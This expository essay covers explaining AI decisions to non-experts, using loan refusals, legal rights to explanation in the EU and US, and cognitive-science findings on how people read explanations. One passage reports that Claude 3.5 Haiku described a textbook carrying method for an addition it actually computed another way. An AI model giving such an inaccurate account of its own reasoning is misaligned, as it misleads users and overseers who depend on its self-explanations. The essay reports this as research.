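# Explaining AI Decisions to Non-Experts: What Cognitive Science Contributes and How Explanations Are Tested

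## Explaining an AI decision to a non-expert: the basic ideas

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to show people why an AI system gave the output it did. Researchers worked on the problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when "expert systems" ran on rules that people had written by hand. Interest returned in the 2010s, as systems that learn from data began to contribute to medical diagnoses, loan decisions and jail sentences. Many of the people these explanations are meant for are non-experts, people without training in machine learning. In a loan decision, both the borrower and the bank employee who uses the system every day are usually non-experts.

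Suppose a bank runs a loan application through a model trained on past loans, and the model's score leads to a refusal. The applicant will want to know which facts counted against them, whether the bank has those facts right, and what they could change before applying again. Some of this is becoming a legal entitlement. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, describes a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data behind an AI refusal, and offer a way to correct mistakes. The data alone won't tell the applicant which item mattered, though. Under the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the US consumer finance regulator, lenders could rely on a standard checklist of reasons only if the reasons they ticked were specific and were the principal ones. (In May 2025 the regulator withdrew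 a related document on complex algorithms, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022).)

The loan officer, by contrast, has to decide whether to accept the score. The officer knows lending and may know something about this applicant that isn't in the model's data, such as a new job that starts next month. An explanation helps if it lets the officer see whether the score leaves out something like that.

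An auditor cares less about this one applicant than about the pattern across thousands. Nobody could spot a proxy from a single refusal, because a proxy is a harmless-looking input that stands in for something a lender may not consider, such as race. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

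So the applicant mostly needs a local explanation, which explains one decision, and the auditor needs a global explanation, which explains how the system decides in general. The officer could use some of both. A local explanation can be true and still be a poor guide to how the system works overall. For example, a short rental history may have led the system to reject this application even if rental history hardly matters for other applicants.

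### Why the reasons are hard to state

In an ordinary program, a developer writes the rule, for example "refuse if debts exceed 40% of income", and that line of code is the reason for the refusal. Training a model produces no such line, because the developer supplies past loans and their outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the records. The result is a long calculation that repeatedly combines income, debts and account age, so the effect of any one input depends on the others. Nobody chose the parameters individually, and few of them correspond to anything a lender would recognise. Even a printout of the entire calculation would not give the applicant a reason for the refusal. Language models are also hard for their developers to explain. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the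 company's model Claude performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and the strategies encoded in them are inscrutable even to the people who trained it.

One way round this is to build a model simple enough to read. A classic example is a credit scorecard, which adds points for income, subtracts points for missed payments, and compares the total with a pass mark. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "glass-box" for models whose designers specify the decision logic explicitly and keep it small enough for a person to follow. The other way is to keep the opaque model and use a second procedure to explain its decision afterwards, usually called a post-hoc explanation. This procedure might estimate which inputs mattered most, or look for a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision.

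The difference matters because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. This can't happen with a scorecard, which is its own explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer readable models where they are feasible, but for many modern systems, including language models, nobody knows how to build a readable version.

### Faithfulness, understanding and trust

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the system does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates it from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive while missing the computations that influenced the output. Faithfulness is also separate from the quality of the decision. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes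 "explanation accuracy" from "decision accuracy". If a model rejects a creditworthy borrower because of a mistyped address, an explanation that names the address is faithful even though the decision is bad.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's "reasons" directly. Researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the inputs that the explanation named and checking whether the output changes. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that these tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a simpler criterion, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is practical, but the result depends partly on the observer. If an observer couldn't follow an exact explanation, it would fail the test, and researchers couldn't tell whether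 the explanation or the observer's reading of it was at fault, which is a good reason to measure faithfulness and understanding separately.

A person's mental model of a system is their own idea of how it works, which they use to predict what it will do. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, define understanding as a match between that mental model and the way the system turns inputs into outputs. If the applicant comes away believing that too much debt caused the refusal, when the system refused them because of a short credit history, their mental model is wrong. They might pay off and close their oldest credit card, expecting their score to rise, and end up with a lower one.

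A definition like this is useful because anyone can test it by showing people new cases, asking what the system will do, and counting how often they are right. But people can score well without understanding the system. If the model approves 90% of applicants, someone who always guesses "approved" will be right 90% of the time.

Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is the behaviour of following its advice, and either can easily occur without the other. An officer who thinks poorly of the model may follow it anyway because overruling it means filling in a form. A bank should want calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability. If the model gets eight in ten borderline applications right, the ideal officer follows it on those eight and overrules it on the other two. Following it on those two as well is overreliance.

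More trust is therefore not an improvement in itself, yet 58.8% of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed listed enhancing trust among the goals of their explanations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer can make the error harder to detect and encourage people to over-rely on the system.

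### Faithful but not understood, understood but not faithful

An explanation can be exact and still confuse its readers. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* using signal temporal logic, a notation for stating precisely what a machine must do and when. Engineers often describe such rules as interpretable to humans, but Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had checked it with people other than the authors. So they asked 62 adults to judge whether every plan that obeyed a set of rules would win a simple game of capture-the-flag for a robot team. The rules were faithful to the permitted plans because they defined them.

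Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as a decision tree made no detectable difference. People who knew this kind of logic did somewhat better but also tended to be overconfident. Across all participants, confidence was almost the same for wrong answers as for right ones, so they largely couldn't tell when they had misunderstood the rules.

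An explanation can also be easy to follow but fail to describe what the model did. Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The two-path account is incomplete, because the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, but it still differs greatly from the school method.

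This example also shows a weakness in defining understanding as a match with behaviour, because predicting a system correctly on easy cases is weak evidence of understanding it. Someone who believed Claude's account would correctly predict 95, and would keep being right for as long as the model added correctly. Their misunderstanding would become apparent only when the model made an error. They would expect the kind of error a schoolchild makes by forgetting to carry, but the model might instead give a sum with the right last digit and the wrong size.

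### Three kinds of expertise

Judging an explanation requires people from at least three fields, because it can fail in three different ways. AI researchers can run experiments on the model to check whether the explanation is faithful to it. A domain expert, who knows lending or radiology but not necessarily AI, can check whether the explanation covers what matters to the decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. The radiologist had already found the lesion, and the map adds nothing about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next. A layperson would probably miss that. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly note that a layperson may find an explanation full of medical terms convincing where a doctor sees faulty reasoning. Cognitive scientists can run experiments on people to find out what readers took away from the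 explanation. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) argued that AI researchers had been neglecting this last part and were mostly building explanations for themselves.

### How often anyone tests explanations on people

Miller and colleagues supported the complaint with a small count of papers from the "Related Work" reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They excluded one of the 23 items, a survey of cognitive science research, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be on topic. Three of those 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Of the remaining 14, four evaluated their explanations with data from human behaviour. Miller and colleagues described the count as merely illustrative, and 14 papers from one reading list are too few to show much more.

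Eight years later Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, applied the same criterion on a much larger scale. (They cite the earlier count as 23 workshop papers with no empirical testing, which doesn't match Miller and colleagues' own table.) They spent three months working with a professional librarian to develop a search of Scopus, a large database of academic publications. The first search found papers whose title or abstract contained either "XAI" or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". It excluded reviews and anything not in English, and returned 18,254 papers. The second search kept only those whose title or abstract also had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview".

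That left 253 papers, and three people scored each one. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest included a human evaluation and 109 did not. The 0.7% in the headline is 128 divided by 18,254.

The figure is almost certainly too low. The search terms don't include "user study", a standard name for this kind of test. Nobody read the 18,001 papers that the second search excluded, so a paper whose abstract announced a user study with 60 participants would have been missed unless it matched another search term. The larger set also includes papers that weren't meant to help non-experts, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, and this lowers the percentage further. Suh and colleagues reply that even if the figure were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%.

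Judging from other counts, the error is probably about that size or slightly larger. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) gathered 82 papers from healthcare alone. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024 at the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 65 of the papers (11%) reported a user study, which is half of Suh's total from just three conferences in two years. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own reading in 88% of 25 spot checks. Nauta and colleagues, whom Suh and colleagues cite, had earlier surveyed 300 papers and put the share at one in five. Between a tenth and a fifth looks like a fairer estimate for papers at AI conferences, and user studies are more common at venues for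 human-computer interaction.

Of those 617 papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches how the model works. Machine-learning researchers check explanations against the model about five times as often as they test them with readers.

Even studies with human participants are often poor tests of understanding. Of the 128 such papers Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and a number relied on two or three domain experts. Many recruited college students to judge explanations meant for other groups, such as doctors or pilots. Many also asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the system was explainable. The answer shows a person's impression of the system but not their mental model of it, so the share of papers that tested comprehension must be smaller than the share that involved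 people.

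## Deciding who needs the explanation and what it must let them do

Before anyone can test an explanation, they have to decide who it is for and what it should let that person do. A refused applicant might want to overturn the refusal or to apply successfully next year, and these goals require different information.

### What an explanation can be for

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call the first aim contestability and the second recourse. Contesting means trying to change a past decision, and recourse means changing a future one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, add that someone seeking recourse accepts that the bank was right to refuse and wants to become an applicant it would be right to accept, whereas someone contesting the decision thinks the bank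 was wrong.

Explanations for recourse are usually counterfactual, meaning they state a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision, such as $5,000 more in income. The person must be able to make the change, and since people differ in what they can change, several options are better than one. But these explanations do not give a rejected applicant any reason to think the decision was a mistake.

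To identify what would give such a reason, Freiesleben and colleagues separate three things that are easily confused. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%. The first is whether this applicant would in fact repay, which nobody knows yet. The second is her chance of repaying given her true circumstances. The third is the model's estimate of that chance, based on whatever the bank has on file. The bank means to approve when p(x) > τ, where x is her true data, p the true probability and τ the 80% threshold. It actually approves when p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the estimated probability and x̃ the recorded data. She has grounds to contest a refusal if it is wrong about whether she would repay or about what her true data warrant.

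An incorrect record is the simplest evidence. If the file gives her income as $32,000 when she earns $52,000, and the right figure would have brought approval, then by its own standards the bank should reverse the decision. A fact the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better job, can also justify a reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues also count "predictive multiplicity", where several equally well-supported models give different predictions for the same person, so that her refusal depended on which one the bank picked. An applicant can't discover that alone, because only the bank can train and compare the models.

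Standard explanation methods supply little of this evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of LIME, a method that estimates how each input affects the score for cases close to the applicant's. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would raise her chance of approval. Larger loans are usually harder to repay, so this result shows that the model is inaccurate somewhere near her case, but the model might still be right about the loan she asked for.

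Huang and Grote are similarly pessimistic about counterfactuals. A program that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might return "lower your debts", which would not alert an applicant that her income is wrong on file. She might spot the error if the program happened to return income. Huang and Grote suggest letting people try a limited number of their own "what if" cases on the model, so she could at least ask about income directly.

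A loan officer or doctor deciding whether to follow the system's output needs to know how often the system is right about cases like this one and which relevant facts it didn't have. The applicant's counterfactual isn't much use to the officer. It might show that the case was close, but not whether another $5,000 of income should have changed the decision.

An auditor, by contrast, judges whether anyone should use the model at all. Huang and Grote call this justification. It depends on the model's track record across everyone it scores. Checking that record takes statistical training, so experts have to do it and the public has to rely on them. A person contesting a decision has to find the error, but in an audit the bank has to show that its model is reliable. Some faults are visible only when the model is examined as a whole. Huang and Grote cite the use of health costs as a stand-in for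 health needs. A patient who has received too little care will have low costs, and an explanation of that patient's low score could be accurate without revealing that the model was predicting the wrong thing.

### Finding out what people need

Developers have better ways to identify these needs than guessing. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a bank of questions users might ask about an AI system and discussed it with 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on AI products. Some questions are about the system in general: what data it learned from, what its output means, how accurate it is, and how it works overall. The others are about a particular result: why the user got it, why they didn't get a different one, what would happen if some input changed, how to get another result, and what could change without affecting the result.

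The list is useful because each question needs a different kind of answer. "Why not" deserves a separate entry because people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. But Liao, Gruen and Miller built the list partly around what existing explanation algorithms could answer, and they learned about users' needs from designers rather than users. A team using the list should therefore discuss it with the people concerned and allow for questions that aren't on it.

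An interviewer can ask someone the bank has refused what they did after the letter arrived and where they got stuck. With a loan officer, it makes more sense to go through old cases, including some the model got wrong, and ask what the officer would have wanted to know before overruling the model. It also helps to ask people what they think a given number means. *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) cites an ethnographic study in which business analysts took an accuracy score to mean the system was good or bad, while data scientists looking at the same score thought about which kinds of error the system was making.

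### From a question to the content of an explanation

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) describes Jane, a fictional 67-year-old retiree whose bank refuses her a loan to renovate her home. The system attributes the refusal to her credit score and financial history. Jane has always been careful with money and wonders whether the real reason was her age or her retirement.

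"Credit score and financial history" doesn't answer her question, because it names two categories of data but no fact she could check. Telling her that age was not an input wouldn't be enough either, because the source of her income could be a proxy for age.

Suppose the main reason was low income, and the bank's file includes her state pension but leaves out a private one. Jane can find the mistake only if the notice gives the income figure the model used. If the file is correct, she needs to know how to get a different result. She could apply for $18,000 instead of $25,000, but she can't change her age, even if the bank would have approved her at 50.

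| Reader | Question | What the explanation has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Jane, contesting | Was this a mistake, or was it my age? | The main reasons, the figure on file for each, whether age or anything that tracks it counted, and how to send a correction |
| Jane, reapplying | What would get me a yes? | Changes she could realistically make, with amounts |
| Loan officer | Should I follow the score this time? | How often the model is right about retired applicants, and what it has no data on |
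| Auditor | Does the model treat older people unfairly? | Approval and repayment rates by age, and the effect of inputs that track age |

Each row also suggests a test. For example, a researcher could give the notice to people in Jane's position and count how many find the missing pension.

### Evidence that readers differ

Ehsan and colleagues showed videos of three robots to people with and without a background in AI. In the videos, each robot crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to trapped space explorers. The robots took the same actions and differed only in how they explained them. One gave its reasons in ordinary language, another only announced each action, and the third displayed the numbers its algorithm used to rank possible moves. Those numbers determined each move, but they don't show why one move ranked above another.

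Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, and the people with an AI background were more likely to. Each group also found uses for the explanations that the researchers had not intended. The study measured perceptions, such as how intelligent or understandable each robot seemed, so it can't show who understood the robots best. But it gives developers a good reason not to assume that other people will react to an explanation as they do.

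A November 2026 study used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with patient proxies (people standing in for patients). According to a news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. Perhaps patients care more about what could have turned out differently, but satisfaction ratings can't establish that, and the proxies weren't facing the diagnosis themselves.

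Non-experts also differ from one another. Ahn and colleagues had laypeople judge six styles of explanation in written scenarios that included loans, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and film recommendations. Explanations that contrasted the outcome with an alternative were not the most preferred or the easiest to understand overall. Preferences varied with the situation and with personal factors, such as how much mental effort the explanation took.

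In 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute used two citizens' juries to find out how much people would want an explanation if it meant a less accurate system. The juries, in Coventry and Manchester, each had 18 members of the public, who spent five days on the subject. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports how jurors chose between three AI systems with different combinations of accuracy and explanation in four scenarios. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to transplant patients, but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

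The jurors' reasons fit the idea that an explanation's value depends on what people can do with it. Those who favoured explanation said that it would help people improve their prospects and make it easier to find and fix bias. A rejected job applicant can do more with an explanation than someone having a stroke. There were only 36 jurors, so their votes are a rough guide to public opinion, and the scenarios assumed a trade-off that real systems don't always face.

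### What the law requires, and of whom

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The "controller", the organisation responsible for processing the data, must provide this information. Scholars have disagreed over whether this entitlement amounts to a right to an explanation. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in its preamble.

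The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had turned away a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her unable to afford €10 a month. According to the judgment, the information the agency gave CK had suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the agency should give her the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding twelve months so that she could check the result.

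The Court of Justice held that CK has a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would meet the standard, and the complexity of the system does not excuse a company from meeting it. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

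CK therefore gets an explanation she can read, but not the means the expert wanted her to have for checking it against the calculation. The Court requires the explanation to be faithful and understandable, but she must rely largely on others to verify that it is faithful.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act places a separate duty on the "deployer", the organisation using the system. In lending, that would usually be the bank, not the company that built the software. The duty applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. When a decision based on such a system's output has legal or similarly significant effects, the people affected can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law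 doesn't already provide it.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which this right applies. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, but the amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, defers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows, so its date did not move. Whether anyone can use it yet is less clear. The postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems that were already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could cite either point to argue that it doesn't yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

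Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, borrowers in the EU can also ask the lender for a clear explanation of their creditworthiness assessment and for a review of it. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) points out that this right applies if automated processing is "involved" in the assessment, whereas the GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

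In the US, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice stating the principal reasons, a duty that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For scoring systems, the official commentary limits those reasons to "factors actually scored" and forbids omitting any factor that was a principal reason. The duty comes from the statute and its implementing rule, Regulation B, so it remained in force after the regulator withdrew its 2022 circular on complex algorithms.

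### Can a notice satisfy the law and still fail its reader?

Górski says technical explanations of credit scores may be a "regulatory fiction" that complies with the rules but is of no use to the person who receives it. The US rules on reasons mainly concern whether the reasons are true and complete. A notice telling Jane that the principal reason was "length of credit history" could be accurate and still not tell her how long the bank thought her history was, or how long would have been enough.

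The EU standard is more demanding. The Court said that the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people express their view and contest the decision, but its example of a sufficient explanation is close to a counterfactual, which is better suited to recourse. If Freiesleben and colleagues are right, a company could follow the Court's suggestion exactly and leave CK unable to tell whether her score was wrong.

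One good reply is that people don't have to rely on the explanation alone. They can also demand a copy of their data under the GDPR, which would expose a wrong income figure, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that existing law already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. On this view, an explanation that the reader can't understand doesn't comply with the law. Another good reply is that a notice can be useful even if its reader learns nothing from it. A lender that must disclose its real reasons can't refuse someone because of their race and then blame their credit history, at least if a regulator checks.

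The second reply explains why the notices are worth having, but it doesn't help Jane. The first reply is right about what EU law requires, but a company may not find out that its explanation was inadequate until someone complains, and few people will pursue a complaint as far as CK did. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, yet more than five years later she was still in litigation over what the agency had to tell her.

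## What cognitive science has found about how people take explanations

Readers add their own ideas to an explanation, so a bank can give an applicant the true reasons for a refusal and still leave her with a wrong idea of what happened. Readers compare the outcome with the one they expected, think of causes the writer left out, and guess why the writer mentioned one fact and not another. Psychologists and philosophers studied these habits for decades before anyone tried to use their findings in AI. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and picked out the findings that most AI researchers seemed not to know.

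### Why this and not that

When people ask "why?", they have an alternative in mind, which Miller calls the foil, and the right answer depends on it. Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of small creatures by features such as legs, eyes and wings. Suppose it labels a picture "fly". If the user expected a beetle, a good answer is that this creature has five eyes and a beetle has two. That answer is useless to a user who expected a bee, because bees also have five eyes in Miller's simplified table. This user needs to know that the creature has no stinger and only two wings.

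People seem to think about what didn't happen even when they judge simple physical events. Miller describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they judged collisions between two balls. Their gaze followed the path a ball would have taken if the two had not collided.

An applicant who is refused a loan may compare herself with a colleague who got one, or with her own successful application three years ago. Her shorter credit history might explain the difference from the colleague, while a debt she has taken on since might explain the difference from last time. The writer of the refusal letter rarely knows which comparison she has in mind, but can at least state the one the letter uses, for example "compared with applicants we approved for this amount".

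"Why" is ambiguous in another way. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?" Physics explains why planets are round, but ball bearings are round because someone made them that way for a purpose. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her could be asking how her data led to the refusal or what the bank hopes to achieve by refusing people like her. "To reduce defaults" answers only the second question.

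People don't expect an explanation to include every cause. As Miller notes, most adults can explain to a child why a ball stops bouncing without going back to the Big Bang. People pick one or two causes and treat them as the explanation, and their choice is subject to certain biases, including one about how unusual a cause is. Kirfel and colleagues (2022) found that when an outcome needed both a normal and an abnormal cause, people preferred the explanation that named the abnormal one. When either cause would have been enough, they preferred the normal one. So if a refusal required both a modest income and a very short credit history, and most applicants have modest incomes, readers would expect the letter to mention the credit history.

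Miller argues that people tend to find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless it comes with a cause for the generalisation. Miller's summary, "probabilities probably don't matter", is an exaggeration, as Miller partly concedes by adding that truth and likelihood do matter. A loan applicant who is told that "applicants with short credit histories default more often" may still ask "why would that apply to me?"

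This is awkward for the writer, because a model trained on past loans has learned the correlation but not the reason for it. The writer can truthfully say that the short history lowered the score. A lending expert might add that people with short histories have had less practice at managing debt. That may be right, and readers would probably like it, but it's the expert's theory about borrowers and played no part in the model's calculation. The letter should distinguish any such theory from the factors the model used.

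People also apply the rules of conversation to written explanations, even form letters. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, people expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the listener needs but no more. If a letter mentions that an applicant moved house twice last year, she will assume the moves counted against her, because she will see no other reason to mention them. A bank that prints every input "for transparency" can therefore mislead her without saying anything false. In a conversation, she could ask whether the moves mattered. Miller's imaginary program answers follow-up questions and keeps track of what it has already told the user. A letter can't do this, so its writer has to guess what the reader already believes.

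### Conditions and causes that the reader supplies

Speakers often leave out background conditions because they expect listeners to take them for granted. For example, someone might say "Lightning started the forest fire" without mentioning the dry leaves that the fire also needed. Psychologists call the dry leaves an enabling condition, which is necessary for the outcome but not enough to produce it.

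The psychologist Ruth Byrne showed in 1989 that mentioning another condition an outcome may depend on can change what people are willing to conclude. When people are told "if there was a lightning storm, there was a forest fire" and "there was a lightning storm", most conclude that there was a fire. Byrne's experiments added a second conditional, such as "if there were dry leaves on the forest floor, there was a forest fire". Far fewer people then drew the conclusion, although nobody had told them that the leaves were wet. This effect, called inference suppression, also occurs when an experimenter only prompts people to think of conditions for themselves.

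Byrne has since applied the idea to AI, using a system that predicts whether someone who has been drinking is over the legal limit to drive. Its inputs include how many units of alcohol the person drank and whether they have an empty stomach. Suppose it predicts that John is over the limit and explains that he drank 6 units. The writer wants readers to be able to apply this to Mary, who also drank 6 units.

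1. At first the reader imagines two possibilities: a person drinks 6 units and is over the limit, or a person doesn't and is under it.
2. Mary drank 6 units, so only the possibility of being over the limit is left, and the reader is ready to conclude that the system will put her over.
3. Then the reader remembers that food makes a difference. This adds a third possibility, in which a person drinks 6 units on a full stomach and stays under the limit.
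4. Mary could now be over or under, and the reader doesn't know whether she has eaten. The reader concludes nothing.

The reader may also decide that the explanation of John's result was wrong because it didn't mention food, even if it was faithful. John may have had an empty stomach, and the writer may have thought that the alcohol was the interesting part. "John was over the limit because he drank 6 units on an empty stomach" would have avoided the problem.

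The drink-driving case is a prediction from the earlier experiments, and applying it to AI adds a complication. In the forest example, the reader is reasoning about fires and has good reason to hesitate, because wet leaves don't burn well. With an AI system, the reader is trying to work out what the system will do, and the system may not use the condition the reader has thought of. If it ignored food, it would classify Mary as over the limit whether or not she had eaten, and the reader's accurate knowledge of alcohol would make the system's output harder to predict. Similarly, a borrower with large savings may doubt that a short credit history could get her application rejected, when the bank's model has no field for savings. An explanation needs to mention the conditions readers are likely to think of, including those the system doesn't use.

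Readers also supply alternative causes. If the lawn is wet in the morning, the owner of a new sprinkler may conclude that the sprinkler works. On hearing that it rained overnight, the same person is likely to credit the rain, although it can rain while a sprinkler is running. This is causal discounting: the presence of one cause makes people doubt another. Rumain and colleagues (1983) found a related effect on reasoning from an effect back to its cause. Given only "if it rained the lawn was wet" and the news that the lawn was wet, many people inferred rain. They did so much less often once they had also read that a sprinkler would make the lawn wet. (Strictly speaking, the inference to rain was never valid, so here the extra cause improved people's logic.)

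An example from farming shows how this could affect an AI explanation. A system predicts poor grass growth next month and gives competition from weeds as the reason. The farmer knows that the soil is poor, thinks that is enough to explain the prediction, and disregards the weeds. The explanation would have been more convincing if it had mentioned the soil, either as a second cause or as one the system had ruled out.

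Jane, the retiree who suspected that her bank had refused her because of her age, is in the farmer's position. She already has an explanation, so if the bank tells her the reason was her income, she may discount it. Her suspicion might be right, but if it's wrong, a letter that never mentions age gives her no reason to drop it.

A coincidence in timing can be enough to create a first impression of this kind. Thorstad and Wolff (2016) had a man stand at the back of a lift and move his hands apart each time the doors began to close. The doors reopened each time because an accomplice outside was pressing the button. When asked afterwards what had happened, most passengers gave explanations in which the man had opened the doors. On reflection they were less sure, but many still thought he had something to do with it. An applicant whose refusal arrives the week after she retires has seen a coincidence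 at least as suggestive.

### One cause or several

These are all reasons to give longer explanations that state their conditions and address rival causes, but readers often prefer short ones, even when a longer one is more likely to be true.

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each, so the alien could have the single disease or both of the others. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the more satisfying explanation. This preference is reasonable if all three diseases are equally common, since catching two is then less likely than catching one.

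A second experiment told 144 students how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most lopsided version, 50 aliens had the single disease, 610 had one of the other two, and 620 had the other. The chance that an alien has the single disease is 50/750, or about 7%. The chance that it has both of the others, if they are independent, is 610/750 × 620/750, or about 67%. Over a third of the students still chose the single disease, although the two-disease explanation was about ten times as likely.

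They weren't ignoring the numbers. The more the figures favoured two diseases, the fewer students chose one. Lombrozo fitted a model in which people start with a bias towards the simple explanation and then take the probabilities into account more or less correctly:

odds of choosing one disease ≈ 4 × P(one disease) / P(both others)

When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the one-disease explanation, the odds of students choosing the one-disease explanation were still about two to one (4 × 1/2). The two-disease explanation had to be about four times as likely before the students were evenly split, though the estimate of 4 could be anywhere from 2.3 to 6. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause, because 69% of the students correctly solved a problem that needed the same multiplication. About half of all the students said they had chosen based on probability, but some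 of them had picked the less probable explanation. In another experiment, students who chose a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its disease was.

If two things led to a refusal, readers will probably settle on one of them and may misremember the evidence in its favour, so giving both causes may not be enough. In Lombrozo's last experiment, students accepted the complex explanation when the information left no doubt that it was the more probable one. A letter could similarly remove doubt by stating that neither the income nor the credit history alone would have led to a refusal.

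People's preference for simple explanations has limits and may not extend to loan decisions. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a test with 544 adults. The preference was strongest when one or two causes explained two separate effects, as in the Zorg study. It was modest when a single effect had either one cause or two causes acting together, and it reversed with a third causal arrangement. A loan refusal is a single effect, so the Zorg results probably overstate how strongly an applicant would resist hearing two reasons. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, found that the preference was strong for physical systems and weaker for social ones.

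For some everyday questions, people want more causes. Zemla and colleagues (2017) asked about puzzles such as why China's population was rising despite the one-child policy, and participants preferred answers that listed several reasons. They also seemed to assume that the reasons were true, though some weren't. A long list of factors could similarly make a refusal look well founded, even if those factors had little to do with the decision.

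### Thinking one understands

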